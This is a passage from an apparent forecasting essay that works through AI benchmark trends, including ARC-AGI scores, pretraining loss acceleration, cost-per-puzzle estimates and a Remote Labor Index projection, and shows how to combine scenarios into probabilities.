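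Measurements from inside the labs agree. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists some of his figures:

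| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained about 10 index points over GPT-4o from better pretraining, while o3 gained 22 with almost no improvement in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. A more exact estimate is difficult because labs started using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out.

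Epoch AI found that progress sped up with the new method on three of its four measures but not on the fourth, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on working under such limits. Before adding a new training method to the list for a benchmark, a forecaster should check whether developers are likely to use it on that kind of task.

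Even after the method became public, its effect was hard to predict. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 18%, only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%, and on the public set it took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with Claude's 0.3. ARC Prize reasonably concluded from the score that systems like o1 would do well when they could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning but would still struggle with problems that needed new ones. Three months later, o3-preview scored 75.7%, which ARC Prize called a surprising step-function increase.

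### Greenblatt's 60%, 30% and 80%

Greenblatt gave his own method a 60% chance of beating crowd workers, and a 30% chance of reaching 85%, if it ran on a next-generation model with much better vision. Only a run of his scaffold on such a model could settle these forecasts as worded, and the scores in the table above come from plain prompts. It would be odd to pay for an exact rerun, since an expensive reasoning model would have to write thousands of programs per puzzle when it can solve most of the puzzles directly.

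The scores still allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's advantage remains inside a heavy scaffold. Under a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% on the semi-private set and GPT-4o scored 5%, a gap of 1.13 in log-odds. Claude scored 53.6% with Berman's scaffold and GPT-4o scored 43% with Greenblatt's, a gap of only 0.43. This suggests that about 38% of the advantage remains, though the comparison is loose because the two scaffolds were different.

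GPT-5 Pro's plain score is 3.8 above GPT-4o's in log-odds. If 38% of that gain carried over, Greenblatt's method would have gone from 42% to about 75% on the public set, well above the crowd workers' average of 64.2%. With GPT-5.2 Pro it would have reached about 84%, which is probably too low, since that model scored 90.5% without a scaffold. So the 60% forecast looks too cautious in hindsight. The 30% forecast probably does too, although that depends heavily on which model counts as "next-generation". With GPT-5, the example Greenblatt gave, 85% would have been far from certain.

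The condition about vision seems to have been the wrong one, and the forecasts would have been more useful without it. As ARC Prize later explained, o3-preview could process only text, yet it passed 85% on the semi-private set in its expensive run. This resolves much of the disagreement between Patel and Chollet. Poor vision may well have held GPT-4o back, but a model that was good enough at reasoning could solve most of the puzzles from strings of digits.

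Greenblatt's 80% forecast, that next-generation models handling both images and text would substantially advance the state of the art, came true on any ordinary reading. The best verified scores at the time were 34% on the private set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which take both images and text, scored 70.2% and 90.5% respectively.

A strict reader could still object that text-only o3-preview had already made most of that advance. GPT-5.2 Pro scored just 3 points above the 87.5% from o3-preview's larger run. A better question would have specified which record the new model had to beat, and by how much.

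Greenblatt could reasonably have given this forecast more than 80%. It had no deadline and didn't depend on any particular method, so it covered reasoning models although it didn't mention them. The other two forecasts depended on a single scaffold and a single improvement. However, one success can't show whether 80% or 95% was the better probability.

### Combining a trend with a possible jump

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on small interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, and in May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, a jump that extending the earlier trend would not have predicted. ARC Prize put the cost of that run at $26,000. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

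Scores are higher still with an adapted setup, on which GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, Faisal reports. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) describes criticism that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it. Better memory between steps would have been worth listing separately among possible improvements, with its own estimate of whether the question's rules would allow it.

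A single bell curve around a trend line handles jumps like this badly. It has to be either so narrow that a jump looks impossible or so wide that it is useless if the trend continues. A mixture keeps two scenarios apart and weights them:

P(score above x) = w × P(above x with a new method) + (1 − w) × P(above x on trend),

where w is the chance that a new method breaks the trend before the deadline.

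In May 2026, a forecaster could have applied this method to the November score on the standard setup. The early scores showed no upward trend, so the forecaster would have used the early pace on ARC-AGI-2, about 0.4 in log-odds a month. Six months at that pace would raise the score from 0.43% to 4.5%. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the 90% interval runs from about 1% to 20%. For the new-method scenario, the forecaster would have had little idea what the score would be and would have chosen a median of 50% with a 90% interval from 8% to 92%.

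| Forecast made in May 2026 | Chance of more than 50% | Chance of at least 70.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Trend only | about 0.1% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| New method only | 50% | 28% |
| Mixture with w = 20% | 10% | about 6% |

A forecaster using the mixture would still have been surprised by the actual result, but would have given it a realistic chance. Almost all of that chance comes from the new-method scenario, so its size depends far more on w than on the exact slope of the trend.

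Steinhardt's formula for publication rates can give a starting estimate. If a trend-breaking method reaches this kind of benchmark about once every two years, the chance of at least one in the next six months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. The rate is a judgement, and forecasters can easily overestimate it by remembering only the benchmarks where scores jumped.

Counting methods may also miss some of the jumps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may have come later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning after OpenAI did. If so, someone forecasting one company's results should ask whether that company has already had its jump, while someone forecasting the best result from any company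 has to consider every lab that could take the lead.

For ARC-AGI-3, there was also a good reason to choose a w above 22%: the first models tested were made before the format was public, and labs would soon be able to train on similar games. The jump didn't depend entirely on the largest companies. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an offline system.

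### Faster pretraining in 2026

Both parts of a mixture may need to change if the labs' progress is speeding up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

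Many of the trends that forecasters use come from the slow period. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. If pretraining is now improving quickly as well, a line through the 2024 and 2025 scores leaves out a second source of gains.

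In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress depends on better pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress didn't require better pretraining. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models, which set most benchmark records.

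If loss improves seven times faster, scores won't necessarily do the same. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but was the weaker model. Nobody has published a formula for converting OpenAI's loss into a score on a particular benchmark.

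The speed-up may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing at once. OpenAI's own explanation is similar, mostly crediting long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from AI doing the research. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but can't rule out. The backlog explanation seems most likely to me. If it is right, the pace should fall once the labs have used up the backlog.

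The two views imply very different timelines. OpenAI says its models began producing major mathematical results when their loss fell to about 0.76, and it expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace and almost three years at the old one.

A forecaster who can't tell which pace will continue can extrapolate the trend at more than one. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the record rose from 62.7% to 70.3% in about two and a half months, or 0.14 in log-odds a month. Four more months at that pace would bring it to 80%, and four months at twice that pace would bring it to 88%. Because the trend is based on only two scores, the uncertainty is at least the 8-point difference between those forecasts, even before allowing for the chance of another new method.

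## Forecasting cost per problem

Greenblatt's first two forecasts come true only if the system costs less than $100 per puzzle to run, so the cost needs its own forecast. The cost depends on how many answers the system generates and on the price per token, which can change after the run.

### The formula and what it leaves out

For a system that makes several attempts at each problem,

cost per problem = attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

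Input tokens are the ones the model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes, including its reasoning. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* lists GPT-5.2 Pro's prices as $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. If the model made two attempts at a puzzle, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 34,000 each time, the cost would be

2 × (5,000 × $0.000021 + 34,000 × $0.000168) = $11.63.

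These token counts are guesses, but they are probably about right, because ARC Prize measured $11.64 per puzzle for the model's best run on ARC-AGI-1. The input makes up less than 2% of the total.

Input mattered much more for Greenblatt's system because its prompt was 30,000 tokens long. If GPT-4o had reread the prompt for each of 5,000 programs, it would have read 150 million tokens per puzzle. OpenAI's interface let him request several answers per reading, usually 16 or 32. With 32, the total is about 4.7 million tokens. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports that input was still about half of his bill. He thought requesting 128 answers at a time would roughly halve the total cost, but such requests usually failed. He also estimated that stopping early on puzzles the system solved consistently would save 25 to 35%. Together, the two changes would have cut his costs by about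 two-thirds with the same model at the same prices.

A price cut doesn't guarantee a lower cost per problem. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic charged 75% less for storing prompts for reuse with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more.

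The formula leaves out training and development costs, which are easy to confuse with running costs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) estimates that Greenblatt's system cost about $400 per puzzle. That equals the $40,000 he spent on API calls, mostly during development, divided by the 100 puzzles in his test sample. The verified run used a quarter as many programs under a limit of about $25 per puzzle, which suggests that the full version cost $100 or less per puzzle.

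It also leaves out calls that fail. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that cost $19.69 per puzzle on the public set when its developer ran it and $38.99 on the semi-private set when ARC Prize did. The paper attributes the difference to the system repeatedly retrying requests that had timed out or hit a rate limit. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests succeeded. The explanation is a guess about the more expensive run, but unreliable servers alone could plausibly double the cost.

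One commenter on Epoch AI's price estimates pointed out that falling prices may partly reflect subsidies, since investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. If the subsidies ended, cost per problem could rise without any change in the technology. List prices can also be higher than what customers pay. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) notes that list prices omit discounts for bulk processing, reused prompts and large contracts, and that one model had three different prices on the day it came out.

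Some developers calculate the cost of their own systems from hardware time instead. For example, *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle for a small model, which is less than a second on a GPU rented at $3 an hour. The paper compares this with $0.040 for one of OpenAI's cheap models, a 57-fold difference. But OpenAI's price also has to cover staff, idle machines and any profit, so part of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

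### The price of a few more points

Before revising any programs, Greenblatt scored 34% with his best prompt and 2,048 programs per puzzle, and each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Because cost is roughly proportional to the number of programs, gaining g points multiplies the cost by about 2^(g/3). Gaining one point therefore raises the cost by about 26%, and gaining ten points multiplies it by about ten.

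Revision then fixed about 20% of the remaining failures. If the system solves a fraction s of the puzzles before revision, its final score is

s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.8s.

A final score of 70% therefore requires s = (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 62.5%. At 3 points per doubling, the 28.5-point rise from 34% takes 9.5 doublings, or about 1.5 million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's figure is 2^21, about 2.1 million. The difference probably comes from rounding. His estimate that reaching 50% without revision would take 100,000 programs implies 2.85 points per doubling, and at that rate the same rise takes almost exactly ten doublings.

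Ten doublings, from 2,048 programs to about two million, multiply the cost by 1,024. For two million programs to cost less than $100, 2,048 would have to cost less than 10 cents. The leaderboard allowed about $25 for that many. Revision already lowers the cost considerably, since reaching 70% without it, at 2.85 points per doubling, would take about 13 million programs.

The extrapolation is also shaky. Greenblatt expected the linear trend to fail in fewer than ten more doublings. If each doubling instead removed a constant share of the remaining failures, starting with a 3-point gain, reaching 70% with revision would take about nine million programs rather than 1.5 million.

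Comparing systems that start from different scores is easier in log-odds. The table shows how much each gained for every doubling of cost.

| Comparison | Cost multiplied by | Score | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method before revision, ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 34% to 37% | 0.13 |
| o3-preview, smaller and larger runs, ARC-AGI-1 | 170 | 75.7% to 87.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without and with a scaffold, ARC-AGI-2 | 38 | 31% to 54% | 0.18 |
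| GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 8 | 52.9% to 54.2% | 0.02 |

The top three rows are fairly close, although the systems have little in common. At 0.12 per doubling, going from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%, would cost about 320 times as much. That rate is a useful default for a system that improves through more attempts or longer reasoning, but it comes from very few cases.

In the bottom row, GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle and GPT-5.2 Thinking cost $1.90, but Pro solved just one or two more of the 120 puzzles. ARC Prize similarly found that, on puzzles the released o3 answered at both settings, high reasoning effort consistently used more tokens than medium to reach the same answers. A forecaster with a cost limit should therefore check a model's cheaper settings, and cheaper models in the same family, before concluding that the score can't be reached within the limit.

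A better search method can also substitute for more samples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* lists a scaffold by Pang that keeps a library of reusable program parts. Pang's scaffold scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $2.56 per puzzle, while Berman's later scaffold scored 79.6% for $8.42.

### One run at three prices

OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3-preview when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize used a provisional price, which it revised twice while the token counts stayed the same. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, the model used 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the cheaper run and 57 million in the more expensive one.

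| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cheaper run, per puzzle | Larger run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600, based on o1-pro | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80, based on o3-pro | $26.80 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize rounds the $26.80 down to $26. In December 2024, it published no cost for the larger run but said the run used about 172 times as much computing. Multiplying $20 by 172 gives roughly the $3,400 reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. A news story republished by BusinessGhana rounds the larger run's cost to $3,000 before the March revision and $30,000 after it. In the same story, ARC Prize's Mike Knoop says o1-pro seemed closer to o3's true cost because of how much computing the model used while answering. Data Phoenix's *The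 newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives the revised figure for the cheaper run as about $200.

With a limit of $100 per puzzle, the cheaper run would have qualified in December 2024, failed in March 2025 and qualified again in December 2025, although its answers, score and token count never changed. At 335,000 tokens per puzzle, the run meets the limit if the price is below about $299 per million tokens. Someone forecasting whether it would count only needed to estimate the chance that the final price would be below $299.

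ARC Prize also seems to have missed a row in the second revision. Its page still lists $167 per puzzle for the cheaper run on the public set, which reflects the March price. The $80 price would give about $22. A question that relied on that page could resolve differently depending on which row was used.

A cost limit should also specify whether it applies to each problem or to the whole run. Sherwood News noticed that the larger run was missing from ARC Prize's chart after the March revision, and that a note limited the chart to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. But the whole run had cost far more than that even at the original price. The repricing can explain its removal only if the limit applied to the cost per puzzle, which rose from $3,400 to $34,000.

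### How fast the cost of a score falls

If reaching a given score costs C today and that cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will be C / f^t after t years. The best current estimate of f comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes research at Epoch AI. The researchers tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over about three years. The cost fell 47% per quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year.

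At that rate, the cost of reaching 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would have fallen from $4,560 per puzzle in December 2024 to about $350 a year later. In fact, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, described this as an improvement of about 390-fold in one year.

That number depends partly on the borrowed price. The fall would be about 290-fold with the original December 2024 price for o3-preview, and about 2,900-fold with the March 2025 price. All of these figures are far above 13.

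A bigger reason is that o3-preview took 1,024 samples per puzzle to score 87.5%. Most of that cost disappeared once a better model could reach that score without so many samples. GPT-5.2 Pro's price was about twice the $80 per million output tokens that ARC Prize used for o3-preview, but $11.64 per puzzle pays for at most about 70,000 output tokens, compared with 57 million tokens for o3-preview. The entire saving therefore came from using roughly 800 times fewer tokens, and a forecaster who looked only at token prices would have expected the cost to rise.

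The cheaper o3-preview run is a useful comparison because it used only six samples. It scored 75.7% at $26.80 per problem. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% for $1.47, so the cost of reaching 75.7% had fallen at least 18-fold. Other models may have reached it for less, but an 18-fold drop is much closer to Epoch AI's average. The decline on a single benchmark can therefore vary greatly with the score, and it is likely to be steepest where the first system to reach a score used brute force.

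Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold a year when a score was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In December 2024, o3-preview had only just reached 87.5%, so a forecaster who knew of this pattern could have assumed a 75-fold annual drop instead of 13-fold. The forecast would have been about $61 instead of $350, though still five times too high.

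The choice of median yearly rate can reverse a forecast. Suppose the question in December 2024 was whether any system would score 87.5% for less than $100 per puzzle within a year, which would require the cost to fall about 46-fold. If the natural log of the yearly rate of decline follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a median of 13-fold gives a 10% chance and a median of 75-fold gives a 69% chance.

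Other benchmarks vary almost as much. Roodman and Bye report declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In an earlier study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only about 3-fold on AIME 2024, though both are competition mathematics.

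Zhu's price index gives a much lower number. It combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. When the same models are followed from month to month, prices fall only about 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and most of the improvement comes from new ones.

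These results don't contradict Epoch AI's. Zhu measures prices per token across the whole market, while Epoch AI measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which is what a forecast needs if it asks whether *any* system will meet a cost limit. Zhu also looked for a decline in cost per completed task and couldn't establish one, but that test is too weak to count against the 13-fold estimate because its token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's trend.

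The cost of setting a new record can rise even as the cost of matching an old score falls. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored about 3% at $2.52 per puzzle in spring 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 that December, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a combination of models that later reached 72.9% at about $39. A forecaster shouldn't estimate the next record-holder's cost by applying the 13-fold decline to the current record-holder's cost.

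### Choosing a cost limit

ARC Prize estimated that it could pay a person about $5 to solve one puzzle. Crowd workers in the H-ARC study earned $10 for five puzzles, which is $2 per puzzle attempted, or about $3 per puzzle solved. A limit of "human cost" therefore needs to be defined as carefully as a human baseline.

ARC Prize's own competition has a much stricter limit of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles. That is $0.42 per puzzle, about a twelfth of its estimate of the cost for a person. The competition is meant to reward efficient methods, and the low limit rules out most large-scale sampling. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the prize score was mostly an engineering problem but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. In December, four teams passed 85% under the competition's limits, so either researchers found those ideas quickly or the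 problem needed fewer of them than the organisers thought.

In the comments on his post, Greenblatt suggested a much looser limit of 10 to 100 times the cost of human labor. By ARC Prize's estimate of the human cost, that means $50 to $500 per puzzle, and his limit of $100 is 20 times the human cost. He wanted benchmarks to give advance warning of what AI systems would soon be able to do. A system that can do a task at ten times the cost of a person will probably be far cheaper within a few years, and a test that excludes it would give no warning of this.

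The amount of warning such a limit gives depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall 13-fold a year, a system that costs ten times as much as a person would match the human cost in about 11 months, and one that costs 100 times as much would take nearly two years. If they fall 4.7-fold a year, these times rise to 18 months and three years.

ARC Prize made a similar but vaguer prediction about o3-preview. The model's cheaper run cost about five times as much as a person, but ARC Prize expected such systems to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline." About a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 beat that run's score for less than a third of the human cost.

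Greenblatt's argument seems right for a forecast meant as an early warning, but a forecast of whether companies will replace paid work this year needs a cost limit close to the human cost. That forecast should probably also include the cost of checking the answers. One reader of Epoch AI's estimates expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because someone still has to retry failures and approve the result.

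### Forecasting score and cost together

Extra spending raises scores, so multiplying separate estimates for a high score and a low cost tends to overstate the chance of getting both. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some system will reach 85%, and that 90% of all systems tested will cost less than $100 per puzzle. Multiplying these gives 45%, but the systems with the highest scores are often the expensive ones. If some system does reach 85%, the chance that at least one such system costs less than $100 per puzzle might be only 60%. The probability of getting both is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

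It is usually easier to choose a few cost limits and predict the best score under each. One simple formula combines the returns to spending with the yearly fall in cost:

L = L₀ + b × (log₂(c / c₀) + t × log₂ f).

Here L₀ is the log-odds of a known score at cost c₀, c is the new cost limit, b is the gain in log-odds per doubling of cost, and t is the number of years. If cost falls by a factor of f, the effect is the same as spending f times as much today.

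The two semi-private o3-preview runs give L₀ = 1.14 at $26.80 and b = 0.11. With f = 13, the formula gives the following scores for ARC-AGI-1:

| Limit per puzzle | December 2024 | Forecast for December 2025 | Result by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 71% | 78% | at least 80% |
| $100 | 79% | 85% | 90.5% |

The forecasts are a little low but fairly good, considering how badly the same value of f predicted the cost of an 87.5% score. Near the top of the scale, extra spending raises the score so little that a large error in cost becomes a small error in score. A forecast of the cost of a particular high score therefore needs a much wider range than a forecast of the score at a particular cost.

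The forecaster has to add a range to turn these scores into probabilities. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the chance of scoring at least 85% by December 2025 is about 51% with the $100 limit and 18% with the $5 limit. With no limit it is 100%, because o3-preview had already reached that score. The probability must never rise as the limit gets stricter, so checking for this is a quick way to catch mistakes in a set of forecasts.

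The formula also assumes that progress is equally fast at every cost. Redwood Research found some evidence for this when it measured AI progress under several limits on the ratio of AI cost to human cost. The doubling time was about three months even under the strictest limits. If the same is true of ARC-AGI-1, tightening the limit from $100 to $5 delays a given score by ln 20 / ln 13 years, or about 14 months. Redwood Research cautions that AI systems may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks, which would make strict limits look easier to meet than they are.

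## Combining the estimates into one forecast

Estimates of trend, effort, new models and cost are usually separate numbers, and some hold only under a condition. The forecaster can combine them into one forecast with the law of total probability. As in the earlier formula for whether a team tries, the forecaster multiplies the chance of each scenario by the chance of the event in that scenario, then adds the results. This works for any number of scenarios, as long as they don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

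Suppose someone in June 2024 wanted to estimate the chance that any system would score 85% on the public set of ARC-AGI-1, for under $100 per puzzle, by the end of 2025. Apart from Greenblatt's 35%, the numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance of 85% | Chance of meeting the cost limit, given 85% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of model appears | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
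| No new kind of model, but a top team spends a year on GPT-4o | 20% | 35% | already included | 7% |
| Neither, and scores follow the trend | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2% |

The total is 30%. About 70% of it comes from the new-model scenario, so that is where further research would improve the forecast most.

It is easy to count the same factor twice in a table like this. Greenblatt's 35% is already based on the $100 limit, so multiplying it by another chance of meeting the limit would count the limit twice. Double counting is harder to notice with trend lines. New models and hard-working teams set the past records, so the trend already includes their usual effect. A forecaster who adds eight points to the trend for "a better model" is predicting that the next model will improve by eight points more than usual.

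The same method works for a range of scores, as in the mixture for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the forecaster combines the probabilities and not the ends of the intervals. Suppose two equally likely scenarios have 90% intervals of 20–40% and 70–90%. Averaging the ends gives 45–65%, a range that is very unlikely under both scenarios. Combining the probabilities gives an interval of about 22% to 88%, though the score probably won't fall between 40% and 70%.

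### Do the five ARC-AGI forecasts agree with one another?

Related forecasts have to be consistent with each other. The probability of reaching a threshold can't rise as the threshold gets higher or fall as the deadline gets later. The overall probability has to lie between the lowest and highest probabilities for the separate scenarios.

The forecasts in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* are consistent with these rules. But in both pairs, Greenblatt gave reaching 85% exactly half the probability he gave beating crowd workers, which looks like a rule of thumb. One way to test it is to fit a bell curve in log-odds to each pair, using his guess that crowd workers would score about 70%.

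| Forecast pair | Above 70% | Above 85% | Implied median score | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team fine-tuning GPT-4o | 70% | 35% | 80% | 0.98 |
| Greenblatt's method on a better model | 60% | 30% | 76% | 1.14 |

If both curves were equally wide, a 60% chance of beating crowd workers would correspond to about a 26% chance of reaching 85%. The constant half gives 30%, which implies slightly more uncertainty about a model that didn't exist yet than about GPT-4o. That is sensible, and the 4-point difference is too small to worry about.

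The lower ends of the curves are harder to defend. They imply an 8% chance that the fine-tuning team would score below 50%, and a 16% chance that Greenblatt's method would do so on a model with much better vision. His system had already scored about 50%, and the team could have run his code. A more careful distribution would move most of that probability to scores between 50% and 70%.

The estimate of one half also depends on the guess of 70%. Crowd workers actually averaged 64.2%, and the same curves give chances of 79% and 69% of beating that score. The chance of then reaching 85% falls to about 44% in both cases.

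Greenblatt's fifth forecast, an 80% chance of a substantial advance, has no condition about vision. Suppose he gave a 70% chance to next-generation models having good vision. If a is the chance of a substantial advance with good vision and b is the chance without it, then

0.8 = 0.7a + 0.3b.

Even if b were 100%, a would have to be at least 71%. This is consistent with his lower forecast of 60% for beating crowd workers with good vision, because an advance could fall short of crowd workers or come from a different method.

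### An illustration: 80% on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

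The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model. The forecast below estimates how likely an agent is to reach 80% by the end of 2027, counting only human-graded scores that cover the full set and are published by then. It illustrates the method as of 5 December 2026, and several of its inputs are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably change.

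In log-odds, the record rose from −3.66 to −0.35 (a score of 41.3%) in about 13 months, or 0.255 a month. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Reaching it by the end of 2027, in a little under 14 months, would take a rise of 0.127 a month, half the past pace. If the past pace continued, the record would pass 80% around June 2027 and reach 96% by the end of the year.

The pace has been fairly steady. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is close to the line between the other two scores. But part of the rise came from better testing conditions, which organisers can't keep improving at the same rate. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a budget of $30 per project for the original tests. By the time of Fable 5, the budget was $150, and agents had up to 24 hours, professional software and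 a second agent that criticised their work.

The trend also relies heavily on a single model. If the record were the next-best score in Anthropic's table, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, the same method would give 76% for the end of 2027, just short of the threshold. Evidence from outside the benchmark is also a reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

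These considerations suggest a median pace somewhat below the past one, say 0.20 a month. A standard deviation of 0.08 gives a 90% range from 0.07 to 0.33. That range is wide, but the pace on ARC-AGI-2 varied by a factor of four between periods.

The next adjustment is for a possible ceiling on scores. Some briefs may be unclear, and graders may prefer the professional's work even when a client would accept either. The best guide to the highest realistic score would be how often a second professional passes, but nobody seems to have measured this.

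Grader disagreement could lower the ceiling further. Mazeika and colleagues used a majority vote of three graders and reported 94.4% agreement. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work failed at the time. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

If each of three graders independently misjudges a fraction e of projects, the majority is wrong on 3e² − 2e³ of them, which is 2.8% when e is 10% and 10.4% when e is 20%. At the higher error rate, a perfect agent would score just under 90%, and an agent with acceptable work on 85% of projects would score about 78%.

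The table combines four possible ceilings, using the formula for log-odds with a maximum score below 100%.

| Highest possible score | Weight | Pace needed per month | Chance of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0.141 | 77% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.164 | 67% |
| 85% | 15% | 0.207 | 47% |
| 75% | 10% | impossible | 0% |

The weighted total is a 61% chance that some agent could score 80% in time.

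Someone still has to test that agent and publish the result. Scale Labs notes that manual grading is slow and expensive, which makes frequent testing difficult. Anthropic's table has no RLI score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic doesn't name the graders beside its own score. Results can also come out before grading is complete. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects, which would have dropped to 14.6% if it had failed all the others. The final score was 15.8%. A 0.3-point difference could easily decide a question if the score were near 80%.

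An automated grader would be faster, but the Center for AI Safety found that its own passed far too many projects. The grader passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human graders passed the model on 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The grader had been accurate on the older models used to calibrate it, so a developer could check a grader in good faith and still publish an inflated score for a new model.

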